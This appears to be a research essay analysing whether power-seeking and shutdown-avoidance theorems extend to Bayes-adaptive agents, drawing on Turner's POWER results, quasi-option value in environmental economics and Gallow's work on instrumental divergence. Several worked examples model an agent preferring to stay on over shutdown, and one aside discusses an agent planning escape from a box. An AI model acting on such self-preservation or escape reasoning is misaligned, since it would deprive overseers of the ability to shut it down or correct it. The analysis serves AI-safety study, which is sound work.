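One of the paper's examples does involve learning. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that tries these moves over many trials, estimates the reward of each and settles on the one that looks best. They show that for every reward assignment that leads it to settle on "down", at least four others lead it to settle on a different move. This is weaker support than it looks, because the algorithm learns the rewards of its actions rather than the dynamics. Each trial also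 starts afresh, so the algorithm cannot lose an option by exploring, whereas an agent that is unsure of its dynamics may get only one attempt.

A reward function can steer an agent to an outcome only if the agent is competent enough to find it. In the same game, DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, never learns to leave the first room. Changing the rewards for things outside that room therefore has no effect on where it ends up, so DQN is not retargetable away from the room.

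### A worked example with hidden states

An unpublished worked example takes the argument a step closer to Bayes-adaptive agents by converting a POMDP into a belief MDP, an ordinary MDP whose states are the agent's probability distributions over the hidden states. Kori and Watanabe, who study such conversions in general, note that this one preserves the agent's maximum expected total reward.

The worked example has nine states, two actions and only one possible observation, so the agent learns nothing from what it observes. Moves that are random in the original problem become predictable changes in the agent's belief. The reward of a belief is the average reward of the states the agent thinks it may be in. The value of each plan is therefore still a dot product between the original rewards and a combination of the original states, so the theorem for rules based on expected utility applies.

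Although BAMDPs are a special kind of POMDP, the example does not directly cover them because it leaves out learning. An agent with nothing to observe can only follow a fixed sequence of actions, whereas a Bayes-adaptive agent chooses its actions based on what it observes. Turner and Tadepalli write that they do not yet see how to apply their main theorem to partially observable problems with infinitely many states. A BAMDP is such a problem when the agent considers a continuum of possible transition rules.

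No published theorem appears to treat power-seeking by Bayes-adaptive agents directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies, learned goals compatible with training, and reinforcement learning in gridworlds (small simulated mazes). Thorstad names several theorems and observes that all but one build on the model of Turner and colleagues. A likely place for an overlooked result is the literature on AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over a mixture of all computable environments. Turner thought someone could extend his 2021 argument to the environments used there, but he did not do so himself.

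### What the utilities are about

The lottery version does not specify what counts as an outcome, and Turner found that the strength of the tendency depends heavily on how outcomes are defined. He imagined an agent that watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and its later actions do not affect what it observes.

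With a four-pixel image, a dead agent has one possible sequence of images ahead of it, while a surviving agent with 49 flips left and four choices each time has 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29. If the agent assigns utilities to whole sequences of observations, survival is at least as good as death in all but a vanishing fraction of every orbit.

If the agent has rewards over states and cares about its long-run average, only the final image matters. Death leads to one final state, and Turner counts 16 for survival, one for each possible image. Survival is then at least as good in 16/17 or more of every orbit. (Strictly, an agent that has to flip exactly one pixel at every step can finish in only 8 of the 16 images, because the number of steps determines whether an even or odd number of pixels has changed. The fraction is then 8/9.)

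The tendency disappears if the utilities are over sequences of actions as well as observations, because a dead agent can still choose which useless action to take at each step, and each sequence of those actions counts as a different outcome.

| Utilities defined over | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Share of each orbit for which survival is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 | 4^49 | At least 4^49/(4^49 + 1) |
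| Final states | 1 | 16 | At least 16/17 |
| Action-observation histories | 4^49 | 4^49 | No tendency either way |

In all three rows the agent knows exactly what each flip will do. Turner observed that with deterministic observations and utilities over observation histories, the required exchanges always exist, because each plan leads to one history with certainty. Unknown dynamics remove this guarantee, because if the agent didn't know which action flipped which pixel, few of its plans would be certain to lead to any particular history. For random environments, Turner said only that the result depends on the details.

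### Why the theorem does not apply directly to the BAMDP

A BAMDP is an MDP with known dynamics, but applying Turner and colleagues' theorems to it directly creates a problem. Each hyperstate includes a belief, so permuting rewards among hyperstates would move reward from one belief to another, and the resulting reward functions would reward the agent for what it believes.

Suppose an agent can end up in only two places, shutdown or a workshop, and only the final place matters. It can shut down at once, walk straight into the workshop, or go there through a gate that sends it down a red passage or a green one. The gate favours one colour, but the agent doesn't know which, so the colour it sees changes its belief about the gate. If we count physical final states, there is one for shutdown and one for the workshop. If one place gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, shutdown is better under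 one of the two possible assignments and the workshop is better under the other.

There are four hyperstates to count: shutdown, the workshop without having tried the gate, the workshop after red, and the workshop after green. If one of these has reward 1 and the others have 0, three of the four possible assignments favour the workshop. But each of those three rewards the agent only if it arrives in the workshop with a particular belief about the gate, which no reward function of the original problem does.

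Other ways of recording the belief give the opposite error. Guez and colleagues' hyperstates contain the whole history of states and actions. If that history keeps growing after shutdown, a shut-down agent enters a new hyperstate at every step, so shutdown is no longer absorbing. Permuting rewards freely among such hyperstates is close to the case in the last row of the table, where the tendency disappears. The direct method could therefore create or erase a tendency, depending on how the modeller records the belief.

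Turner faced a similar problem when a critic pointed out that adding a log of past actions to the state eliminates the tendency, even if the log affects nothing else. He agreed that this happens when rewards can be assigned freely to the enlarged states. But he replied that reward functions carried over from the original problem ignore the log, so the same actions remain optimal. The analogous approach for a BAMDP is to permute rewards only among physical states while letting the agent's plans depend on its beliefs.

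### Averaging the visits over the prior

This can be done by averaging each policy's visit distribution over the environments that the agent considers possible. Let *p*(μ) be the prior probability of environment μ, and let *f*^π_μ be the visit distribution of policy π in that environment. Then

$$\bar f^{\pi}=\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\,f^{\pi}_{\mu},\qquad V^{\pi}=\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\,\big(f^{\pi}_{\mu}\cdot r\big)=\bar f^{\pi}\cdot r$$

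The averaged vector has one entry for each physical state and none for beliefs. It still reflects learning, because the policy can respond to everything the agent has seen, and those responses affect how often the agent visits each state. The expected visits in the earlier two-step example form such a vector, and they account for the agent's switch to the safe action after a failure.

The swap works as before. If the set of averaged vectors for policies that begin with action *a* contains a copy of the set for policies that begin with *a′*, then in every orbit of reward functions on the physical states, at least as many members make *a* a strictly better first action than *a′* as the reverse. This compares only the two actions. To conclude that *a* is also optimal at least as often as *a′* when there is a third action, the swap must leave the agent's whole set of averaged vectors unchanged,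 or some other condition must prevent the third action from affecting the comparison.

The condition applies to the averaged sets, so the agent must be able to produce the copied vector with a single policy, without being told which environment it is in. It is not enough for a copy to exist in each environment separately.

Turner and Tadepalli's results on lotteries assume finite sets. This assumption holds for any finite horizon with finitely many states and actions, although the sets grow quickly. With two actions and two possible results each time, an agent that makes three decisions has 2^7 = 128 deterministic plans, because it needs an instruction for each of seven situations. With ten decisions it has 2^1023. Over an infinite horizon the number of plans is infinite, and Turner noted that some of the definitions in his proofs become hard to state. The simple comparison between two actions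 depends on weaker assumptions. The swap requires only that each set have a highest value, or at least a least upper bound, and each orbit is finite as long as there are finitely many physical states.

### A destination that is certain in every environment

The averaged condition is easiest to meet when the agent is sure where at least one policy leads. Suppose again that only the final place matters, and that the agent can either shut down or enter a region it does not fully understand. If one policy leads to the same place in that region in every environment the agent considers possible, its averaged vector has a 1 for that place and 0 elsewhere. Shutdown has the same kind of vector. Exchanging the two places turns one vector into the other, so the region contains a copy of shutdown. Any other options in the region can raise the best value available there but cannot lower it.

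For example, the region might be a lobby with two one-way doors, one to a study and the other to a cellar. The agent can stay in the lobby, but it has no idea which door is which, so either door gives it an even chance of each room. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to shutdown, the lobby, the study and the cellar. Shutting down is worth the shutdown reward, and entering the region is worth the lobby's reward or the average of the study's and cellar's rewards, whichever is larger.

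| | Region strictly better | Tie | Shutdown strictly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors marked | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Doors unmarked | 14 | 2 | 8 |

Uncertainty about the doors weakens the tendency but does not reverse it. This holds for every possible set of rewards because the lobby is certain under any prior over the doors. A different prior would change the exact numbers, but it couldn't give shutdown a majority in any orbit.

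Having *n* sure destinations strengthens the guarantee to at least *n* members of each orbit favouring the region for every one that favours shutdown. This follows from swapping shutdown's reward with that of each sure destination in turn, as in Krakovna and Kramar's count. With discounting, each sure destination must also be as close as shutdown, since the delay at an entrance can otherwise change the result.

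This argument does not always require certainty. Suppose the agent thinks its attempt to reach the lobby will succeed with probability *q*, and that a failure shuts it down. The attempt is then worth *q* times the lobby's reward plus (1 − *q*) times shutdown's reward. Even if *q* is only 0.1, this total exceeds shutdown's reward whenever the lobby's reward does, because failure leaves the agent no worse off than choosing shutdown. The averaged vector is no longer an exact copy of shutdown's, but the proof only requires that swapping the two rewards reverse the agent's preference, and it still does.

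The same isn't true if a failed attempt can leave the agent in the cellar. The attempt may then be worth less than shutdown even when the lobby is worth more, and the swap no longer guarantees a reversal. The result therefore depends on what the agent's prior rules out as well as on the environment. Tarsney argues that results that depend on substantial assumptions about the environment only weakly support the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals and situations. This condition adds an assumption about the agent's beliefs. That assumption is most plausible for agents that are unsure what most of their actions do but know how to stay where they are. For example, a robot with unfamiliar controls may not know where any of them would take it but still be sure that it will stay in place if it doesn't use them.

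## The case that uncertainty adds a reason to keep options open

In the previous argument, uncertainty only changed which lotteries an agent could choose from. Economists have a different argument, in which uncertainty gives an agent a reason to keep options it would give up if it knew how its world worked. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for wilderness that nobody could restore after it was built on. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. If an agent will learn something useful before its next decision, it loses more by taking an irreversible step today than a comparison of average outcomes suggests.

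### Two doors

Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 and the other leads to nothing. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the reward being behind the left door, and it cannot come back through a door after using it. It can choose now, or it can take a penalty of 0.1 to wait one step and find out which door has the reward.

Committing now means taking the left door, which is worth 0.6. Waiting and learning is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent waits. An agent that already knows which door is correct has no reason to wait, since it can take that door at once and get the full 1.

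If the agent waited and learned nothing, it would still take the left door and end up with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 it would get by committing at the start. Uncertainty alone therefore gives it no reason to wait. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

The difference in value between waiting with and without learning, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, is the quasi-option value. It is easy to confuse with the net advantage of waiting over committing, 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If waiting reduced the payoff by 0.5 instead of 0.1, the quasi-option value would still be 0.4, but waiting and learning would be worth only 0.5, less than the 0.6 from committing, so the agent would commit. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, trace a published dispute to this confusion. The economist A. Myrick Freeman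 had denied that quasi-option value must be positive, but he had calculated the net advantage of waiting, which can have either sign.

Economists usually apply the argument to uncertain benefits. The same arithmetic applies when the uncertainty is about the dynamics, as it is here, where the agent knows what it wants but not which door leads to it.

### Why free information cannot lower expected value

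The argument relies on a general fact about optimal choice. Let *b*(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to environment θ, and *u*(*a*, θ) the payoff of action *a* there. The value of acting on belief *b* is

$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,u(a,\theta)$$

For any one action, the sum is a straight-line function of the belief. With two doors and a probability *b* for the left one, going left is worth *b* and going right is worth 1 − *b*. The agent takes the better option, so the value of its choice is lowest, at 0.5, when *b* = 0.5 and rises towards 1 on either side. The maximum of several straight lines is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never lies above the straight line joining them.

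Before the agent sees a piece of evidence, it can list the beliefs *b′* that it might hold afterwards. Bayes' rule guarantees that these average out to its present belief when it weights each by its probability. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(b')\big]\;\ge\;V(b)$$

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, builds on the statistician David Blackwell's method for comparing sources of information. One signal is more informative than another if every decision maker, whatever the payoffs, does at least as well on average with the first as with the second. Blackwell showed that this holds exactly when every convex function of the resulting belief has at least as high an average under the first signal.

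The inequality allows for information that is worth nothing, because information has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose waiting gives the agent only a hint about the doors, which is correct with probability *q* whichever door has the reward. If *q* is below 0.6, the agent takes the left door whatever the hint, so the hint has no value. If *q* is 0.6 or more, the agent does best to follow the hint, and its expected reward is *q* before the penalty for waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.7.

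After the agent goes through a door, only one course of action remains, so nothing it learns about the doors can help it. The maximum drops out of the formula and *V* becomes a straight line, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

Epstein uses this to settle the all-or-nothing case. Suppose an agent would keep an option open even if it expected to learn little. If it now expects to learn more, the value of keeping the option cannot fall and the value of committing stays the same, so the agent still keeps the option open. Epstein considers this result trivial, but it holds for any payoffs and any prior.

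### Land and factories

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the original wilderness model. A planner can develop a tract of land now, later or never, and cannot undo the development. Let *B*(1, θ) be the later benefit if the land is developed by then and *B*(0, θ) the later benefit if it is not, with θ unknown at the start. If the planner preserves the land now and learns θ before deciding again, the quasi-option value is

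$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),B(1,\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B(0,\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing the option with the best average. By Jensen's inequality, the difference is never negative.

Suppose that developing land now brings an immediate benefit of 1. Later, the developed land brings either a benefit of 6 or a loss of 4, with equal probability, and preserved land brings nothing.

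| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 1 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Preserve now, then decide without learning | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 |
| Preserve now, then decide after learning | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |

A planner who replaces the uncertain benefit with its average compares 2 with 1 and builds. The correct comparison is between 2 and 3, so the planner should wait. Fisher admits that he and generations of other cost-benefit analysts have used the average in this way. Arrow and Fisher proposed correcting for this by subtracting the quasi-option value from the value of developing, like a tax on development. Here the quasi-option value is 3 − 1 = 2, so developing is worth 2 − 2 = 0, less than the 1 from preserving.

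Irreversible actions can still be optimal. If the immediate benefit of developing were above 2, the planner should build at once, even though more information will arrive later. Fisher and Hanemann also warn against treating quasi-option value as an additional benefit of preservation. It is a correction for analyses that ignore future learning, so it is unnecessary when the analysis already accounts for learning, as the Bellman equation for a BAMDP does.

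Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck apply similar reasoning to firms in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher describes their basic case, a factory that makes one widget per period forever. Suppose the factory costs 100 to build and a widget sells for 10 now. Next year the price will move to 15 or 5, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Building now brings expected revenue with a present value of 10 + 10/0.1 = 110, for an expected profit of 10, so a firm following the usual rule would build.

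Waiting a year lets the firm build only if the price has risen. The revenue is then worth 15 + 15/0.1 = 165, for a profit of 65. The price has an even chance of rising, and the profit is discounted by a year, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 65/1.1, or about 29.5. A firm that waited but built whatever the price would expect only 10/1.1, or about 9.1. As in the two-door example, delay is worthwhile only because the firm learns something before it decides.

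Dixit and Pindyck compare this opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The option's value is what the firm gains from being able to postpone, 29.5 − 10 = 19.5. Fisher argues that this real option value and the quasi-option value are formally equivalent, but the proof cancels terms in a way that is valid only if waiting would be the best plan even without learning. With these figures, the quasi-option value is 29.5 − 9.1, or about 20.5 before rounding the two terms. In the two-door example, the real option value is 0.3 and the quasi-option value is 0.4.

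*Information and the Concept of Option Value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) defines "waiting value" as the gain over the best plan without information, and finds that quasi-option value is never smaller than waiting value. Quasi-option value can therefore overstate how much an agent would pay to postpone a decision.

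Some evidence suggests that people respond to future information this way. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) had subjects make a portfolio choice and then an investment choice, and varied how much information subjects could expect in between. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take less irreversible positions.

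### What learning adds to the counting argument

Thorstad objected that the counting argument's permutations of rewards cannot motivate an agent. His objection does not apply to quasi-option value. An agent with a single, fixed reward function keeps both doors available because it may need either one itself.

The two arguments also depend on different features of the rewards. Suppose that the doors lead to two rooms, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent knows both rewards and has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the door to the room it prefers. Committing is worth 0.6 times the larger reward plus 0.4 times the smaller. Waiting is worth the larger reward minus 0.1, so it is better if the rewards differ by more than 0.25. This is true of about 56 per cent of these reward functions (0.75² = 0.5625). An informed agent would not wait under any of them. Swapping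 the rewards of the two rooms does not affect whether the agent waits, because only the size of the difference matters.

The same analysis applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down, for a reward of 0 from then on, or stay on and move to a room it cannot choose. In some environments the room is a workshop, with a reward of 1 at every step, and in the others it is a cellar, with a reward of −1 at every step. The prior probability of the workshop is 0.4. On arrival the agent sees which room it is in, and it can shut down at the next step or remain. With γ = 0.9, and discounted from arrival, remaining forever is worth 10 in the workshop and −10 in the cellar.

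An agent that has to fix its plan in advance shuts down immediately, because staying on forever is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and staying on for one step is worth −0.2. The Bayes-optimal agent stays on for one step, then remains if it is in the workshop and leaves if it is in the cellar. This policy is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

| Agent | Probability of shutting down immediately | Expected value |
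|---|---|---|
| Best fixed plan | 1 | 0 |
| Informed | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0 | 3.4 |

Part of this example generalises to every reward function, without any assumption about symmetry. If an agent prefers to stay on when it has to fix its plan in advance, it also prefers to stay on when it can learn. This is because being able to learn can make staying on more attractive, but can never make immediate shutdown more attractive, since a shut-down agent has no decisions left to make. This is Epstein's all-or-nothing result applied to a BAMDP.

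No equivalent guarantee holds for the comparison between the learner and an informed agent. If the agent could not leave the cellar, staying on would be worth −2, so the learner would shut down immediately in every environment, while the informed agent would still stay on in 40 per cent of them.

The effect in this example is also temporary. In the cellar environments, the Bayes-optimal agent shuts down only one step later than the informed agent. Quasi-option value is a reason to delay an irreversible choice while the agent still has something to learn, and it disappears once the agent knows enough.

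### When better information leads to less flexibility

The argument is less secure for the many decisions about how much of an option to keep. Information raises the expected value of each possible first step or leaves it unchanged. To predict the agent's choice, we need to know whether information raises the value of the more flexible steps by more than that of the less flexible ones.

Epstein gives a condition under which an agent that expects better information keeps at least as much as it otherwise would. Let *x* be the amount the agent keeps, and *J*(*x*, *b*) the highest expected value available at the next decision if the agent then has belief *b*. The condition is that the marginal value of *x*, ∂*J*/∂*x*, is convex in *b*. If ∂*J*/∂*x* is concave instead, the agent keeps no more than it otherwise would. If it is neither, some improvements in information raise the amount kept and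 others lower it. The condition can fail even though *J* is always convex in *b*.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for a highway and can pave more later but never less. An extra acre of farmland is worth nothing later if the planner will want to pave it anyway. If the planner would instead want more farmland than is left, the acre is worth its expected benefit, which is linear in the planner's belief. The acre's value is therefore the larger of zero and a linear function. Because this value is convex in the belief, the prospect of better information raises its expected value and leads the planner to pave less today. The information has no effect if it only distinguishes among cases in which the planner would want to pave more anyway, or only among cases in which the planner would want the lost farmland back.

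Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont published a case in 1984 in which the conclusion reverses. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reproduce its benefit functions in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. A planner decides how much of a resource to keep and can later use any amount up to that limit. Keeping up to 7.85 units (2.5π) does not reduce the planner's payoff, and each further unit kept reduces it by 1.25. There are two equally likely states. In one, every unit used later is worth 2. In the other, using *x* units is worth 1 − cos *x*, which rises and falls, with its first two peaks at 3.14 and 9.42 units.

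A planner who will learn nothing has to use the same amount in both states. At 7.85 units the wave is rising towards its second peak with a slope of 1, so a little more of the resource is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 per unit. This exceeds the cost of 1.25, so the planner keeps more, about 8.90 units. A planner who will learn the state can go back to the first peak in the wavy state. More of the resource then helps only in the other state, so it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 per unit on average, which is less than the cost. The better-informed planner therefore stops at 7.85 units and keeps less flexibility.

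Narain and colleagues reply that such benefits are unusual. They also show that strict quasi-concavity of total value (roughly, having a single peak) is sufficient but not necessary for the effect. Freixas and Laffont had shown that it is sufficient and had offered the example as evidence that it is necessary. When Narain and colleagues replace the later part of the wave with a straight line, the condition still fails, but better information no longer reduces the amount kept.

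A separate disagreement is about what counts as flexible. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm orders machinery before it has information about the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information can lead it to order more or less machinery, depending on its technology. Narain and colleagues argue that the technology also determines which order is more flexible. If workers can easily replace machines, a small order leaves the firm with a wider range of possible output. If they can't, a large order does. By this measure, better information does favour flexibility in this example. I find the reply reasonable, but it means we have to know the technology before we can tell which choice the principle favours. Tarsney had a similar difficulty ranking positions by power.

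A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, gives a more intuitive sufficient condition, which is that the value of information increases with flexibility. This condition always holds in the all-or-nothing case, because information is worth nothing after full commitment. It fails in the Freixas and Laffont example, where the value of information falls from 1 to 0 as the amount kept rises from 6.28 to 9.42 units.

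Attitudes to risk and to the timing of benefits can also matter. Epstein found that people who expect better information about investment returns may save less. For a product whose use may cause harm later, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if a person's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how strongly future risk makes someone set more aside.

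Sometimes both the action and its alternative close off options. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, finds that the initial investment is lower when it might be impossible to reduce later, and higher when it might be impossible to increase later. When both are risks, the initial investment can be either lower or higher. The same is true of the two doors if they might lock while the agent waits.

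### Learning by using options up

In the economists' basic model, information arrives regardless of what the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which development produces the information. Drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast requires some development, while researching the medicinal properties of wild plants does not. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common in decisions about preserving nature, because the main uncertainty there is usually about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation.

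Dependent learning is probably more common for an agent that does not know its dynamics. In Duff and Barto's model, for instance, an agent learns how an action works only by taking it. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, and Freeman (1984) showed that dependent learning can change the conclusion. If the planner can learn about the consequences of development only by developing, the case for at least some development is stronger.

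An example with ten sealed boxes, all of the same type, shows how far the agent uses up its options. A type K box is worth 1 if the agent leaves it sealed and 0 if it opens it, and the reverse is true for type O. The two types are equally likely, and the agent can learn the type only by opening a box.

Without learning, the agent expects 0.5 from each box, opened or sealed, so every plan is worth 5. If it opens one box before deciding about the rest, it averages 9.5. It gets 9 in a K-environment, where it ruins one box and leaves nine sealed, and 10 in an O-environment, where it opens them all. An agent that already knows which environment it is in gets 10 in both.

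In K-environments, the Bayes-optimal agent destroys an option that the informed agent keeps, because information is valuable and it can learn only by giving up a box. The value of information also made it wait at the two doors, where it could learn only while both remained available.

Even an agent that strongly believes the boxes are type K may do better to open one. If *p* is the probability of type K, leaving every box sealed is worth 10*p*, while opening one to learn the type is worth 9*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − *p*. Testing is better whenever *p* is below 10/11, or about 0.91. At *p* = 0.9, testing is worth 9.1 and leaving the boxes sealed is worth 9. But if the agent had to open two boxes to learn the type, testing would be worth only 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, so it would leave them all sealed. Fisher and Hanemann similarly stress that the best policy under dependent learning depends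 on how much development it takes to produce the information.

Testing can also preserve options. At *p* = 0.4, an agent that could not learn would open all ten boxes, for an expected value of 6 rather than 4. An agent that can learn opens one, and in K-environments it then leaves the other nine closed. Attanasi and Montesano find this effect in a more general model, where information may arrive on its own or through development, and more development makes learning more likely. They call the additional gain from information produced by development the testing value. It often leads a planner to develop only part of a resource, so a planner who can test may preserve more than one who cannot.

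The best choice can change again if the agent can learn the type without opening a box. Suppose the odds are even and the agent can wait for an inspection that reveals the type. Waiting would be worth 10 minus the penalty for waiting, compared with 9.5 for opening a box now, so the agent would leave all ten boxes sealed if the penalty were less than 0.5.

A test is also useful only if it can inform later decisions. With a single box at even odds, opening it and leaving it sealed are both worth 0.5, and seeing what was inside cannot improve anything afterwards. An absorbing state leaves the agent with no further decisions, so learning is never a reason to enter one deliberately. An agent that does not know its dynamics may still enter one by accident while testing something else.

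## The case that uncertainty takes options away

The agent at the two doors could learn which one to use by waiting. If it could learn this only by going through a door, both rooms would still be reachable, but the agent could not reliably choose between them. On this view, an option counts only if the agent can reliably exercise it, so an agent that doesn't know the dynamics has fewer options even before it has closed any off.

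### Options the agent has not found

Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. They point out that under some policy you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you therefore have the power to win. POWER has this flaw because it is calculated as if the agent follows the best policy for each reward function, even if the agent could never identify that policy.

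The example has five final states and 10^(10^10) actions. From the start, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. From the left-hand state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right-hand state, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to the fifth. Because three final states can be reached from the right-hand state and only two from the left-hand state, the right-hand state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions. With independent uniform rewards, as γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 3/4 for the right-hand state and 2/3 for the left-hand state.

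Suppose an agent starts out knowing none of this and experiments at random in a simulator. It soon learns how to go left or right and how to reach the three common final states, but it is extremely unlikely to find either rare action in a reasonable time. On the right, this agent can aim for only one final state, which is worth 1/2 on average. On the left, it can pick the better of two, which is worth 2/3 on average. The left state therefore gives the agent more usable power, even though it leads to fewer outcomes.

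To capture this, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy in their definition with pol(*R*), the policy that the agent would actually follow if its reward function were *R*. Informally, this is the best policy it knows about. For γ below 1, the measure is

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R)}(s')\Big]$$

where *s′* is the state that follows *s* under pol(*R*), and the average is over both *R* and *s′*. If pol(*R*) is always optimal, this is ordinary POWER. They then follow one agent through three stages of knowledge, measuring its power at the start in the limit as γ approaches 1. The last column assumes uniform rewards.

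| What the agent knows | What it can get | Power at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | The average reward | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | The best of 3 draws | 3/4 |
| Everything | The best of 5 draws | 5/6 |

The environment is the same throughout. The ignorant agent also reaches a final state, but its policy does not depend on its reward function, so it does no better than a random draw. Going left increases the power that an agent at the middle stage can use, although going right would give it more POWER in the original sense.

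In a short talk published under the name TurnTrout, Turner gives another example, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone. Human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of twitches might incapacitate every soldier watching, and an optimal policy for almost any goal would begin with it. The original measure therefore still assigns this person a lot of power. Turner proposes instead to measure how well a particular learning algorithm could achieve many different goals from that position, given the person's history of observations and each goal in turn.

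The difficulty is deciding which policies an agent could find. Ben Pace, who was in the audience, said that much seemed to depend on what counts as an attainable policy. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or stopping its search after a certain time, but admitted that he had no clean answer yet. Another questioner, Rob Miles, asked whether someone in a box who can already think of a good plan for getting out has the power now or only after escaping. Turner replied that an agent with consistent beliefs should not necessarily expect to gain power, because its present estimate of its power already reflects what it expects to happen. That estimate would rise if the agent had thought escape too hard and someone then let it out.

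The Bayes-adaptive model assumes an answer to Pace's question, since its agent can compute anything that follows from its prior. The model also suggests an answer to Miles, because the value of a hyperstate includes what the agent expects to learn. An option the agent cannot use yet still counts if the agent can learn to use it in time. Turner and colleagues' formula leaves this out because pol(*R*) depends only on the physical state, while a learner's policy depends on its history. The formula could therefore rate a fast learner no higher than an agent that will never learn, if it is applied to an agent's current best guess.

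### More choices against more chance

The lottery ticket is an option that the agent can exercise only by luck. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), examines how luck affects the choices of an agent with random desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown to us, and models them as a utility for each possible history of the world. The utilities are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around a common mean. In most of his results, a history includes the agent's own choices, so two different acts never lead to the same history.

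Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, however many outcomes each might lead to. This result compares complete plans rather than first steps, so it doesn't refute the counting argument. A first step can begin many plans, which produces a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later.

Gallow's illustration is a game in which the agent can take a prize each day or wait for the next day's prize, and taking a prize ends the game. With five prizes there are five plans, of which only one takes the prize on the first day. If every plan is certain to deliver its prize, the first prize is the best of the five only a fifth of the time, so the agent waits with probability 4/5. (Gallow distinguishes agents that commit to a whole plan at the start from agents that predict what they will want to do at each later stage. The two can behave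 differently when, for example, somebody has predicted the agent's choice and rewarded it accordingly. In a BAMDP, both methods give the same optimal value.)

He also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which he proves for the case where the utilities have a common normal distribution. An act that could lead to many histories has an expected utility that averages many independent draws. High and low draws partly cancel, so the average is usually close to the mean. With several acts to choose from, an act that is close to the mean is rarely the best. It is also rarely the worst, but that doesn't help it get chosen. Gallow measures the spread of an act's expected utility by

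$$\sigma\,\lVert P_A\rVert=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the utility of one history and *P_A*(*W*) is the probability that act *A* leads to history *W*. The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an even chance of two results, and 0.1 for an even chance of a hundred.

The effect can be modest. Suppose that one act has a certain result and two others each give an even chance of two results. If desires are drawn at random from a normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. Gallow also proves that, however much an act leaves to chance, it is the best of *n* acts with probability at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is a quarter when there are three acts.

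The two biases conflict when the action that leads to more choices also makes the future harder to predict, which is common. A reader of Gallow's June 2023 draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, responded with a long decision problem in which investing early in technology gives the agent more control later. Gallow agreed that random desires are somewhat biased towards such plans because there are more of them, but said they are also somewhat biased against them because they are less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in that problem.

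The answer is easy to work out in a simpler problem where the alternative is a single exit with a certain result. Any one plan in the other branch beats the exit half the time, so the branch as a whole does so at least half the time. Under Gallow's assumptions, chance can cancel the advantage of having more choices but can't reverse it.

Uncertainty can reverse the advantage of having more options when the more predictable branch also offers a choice. Suppose one branch offers two plans with certain results, and the other offers three plans, each equally likely to lead to any of a hundred results of its own. If all five plans had certain results, the branch with three would contain the best one 60 per cent of the time. With the uncertainty and normally distributed utilities, this falls to about 29 per cent.

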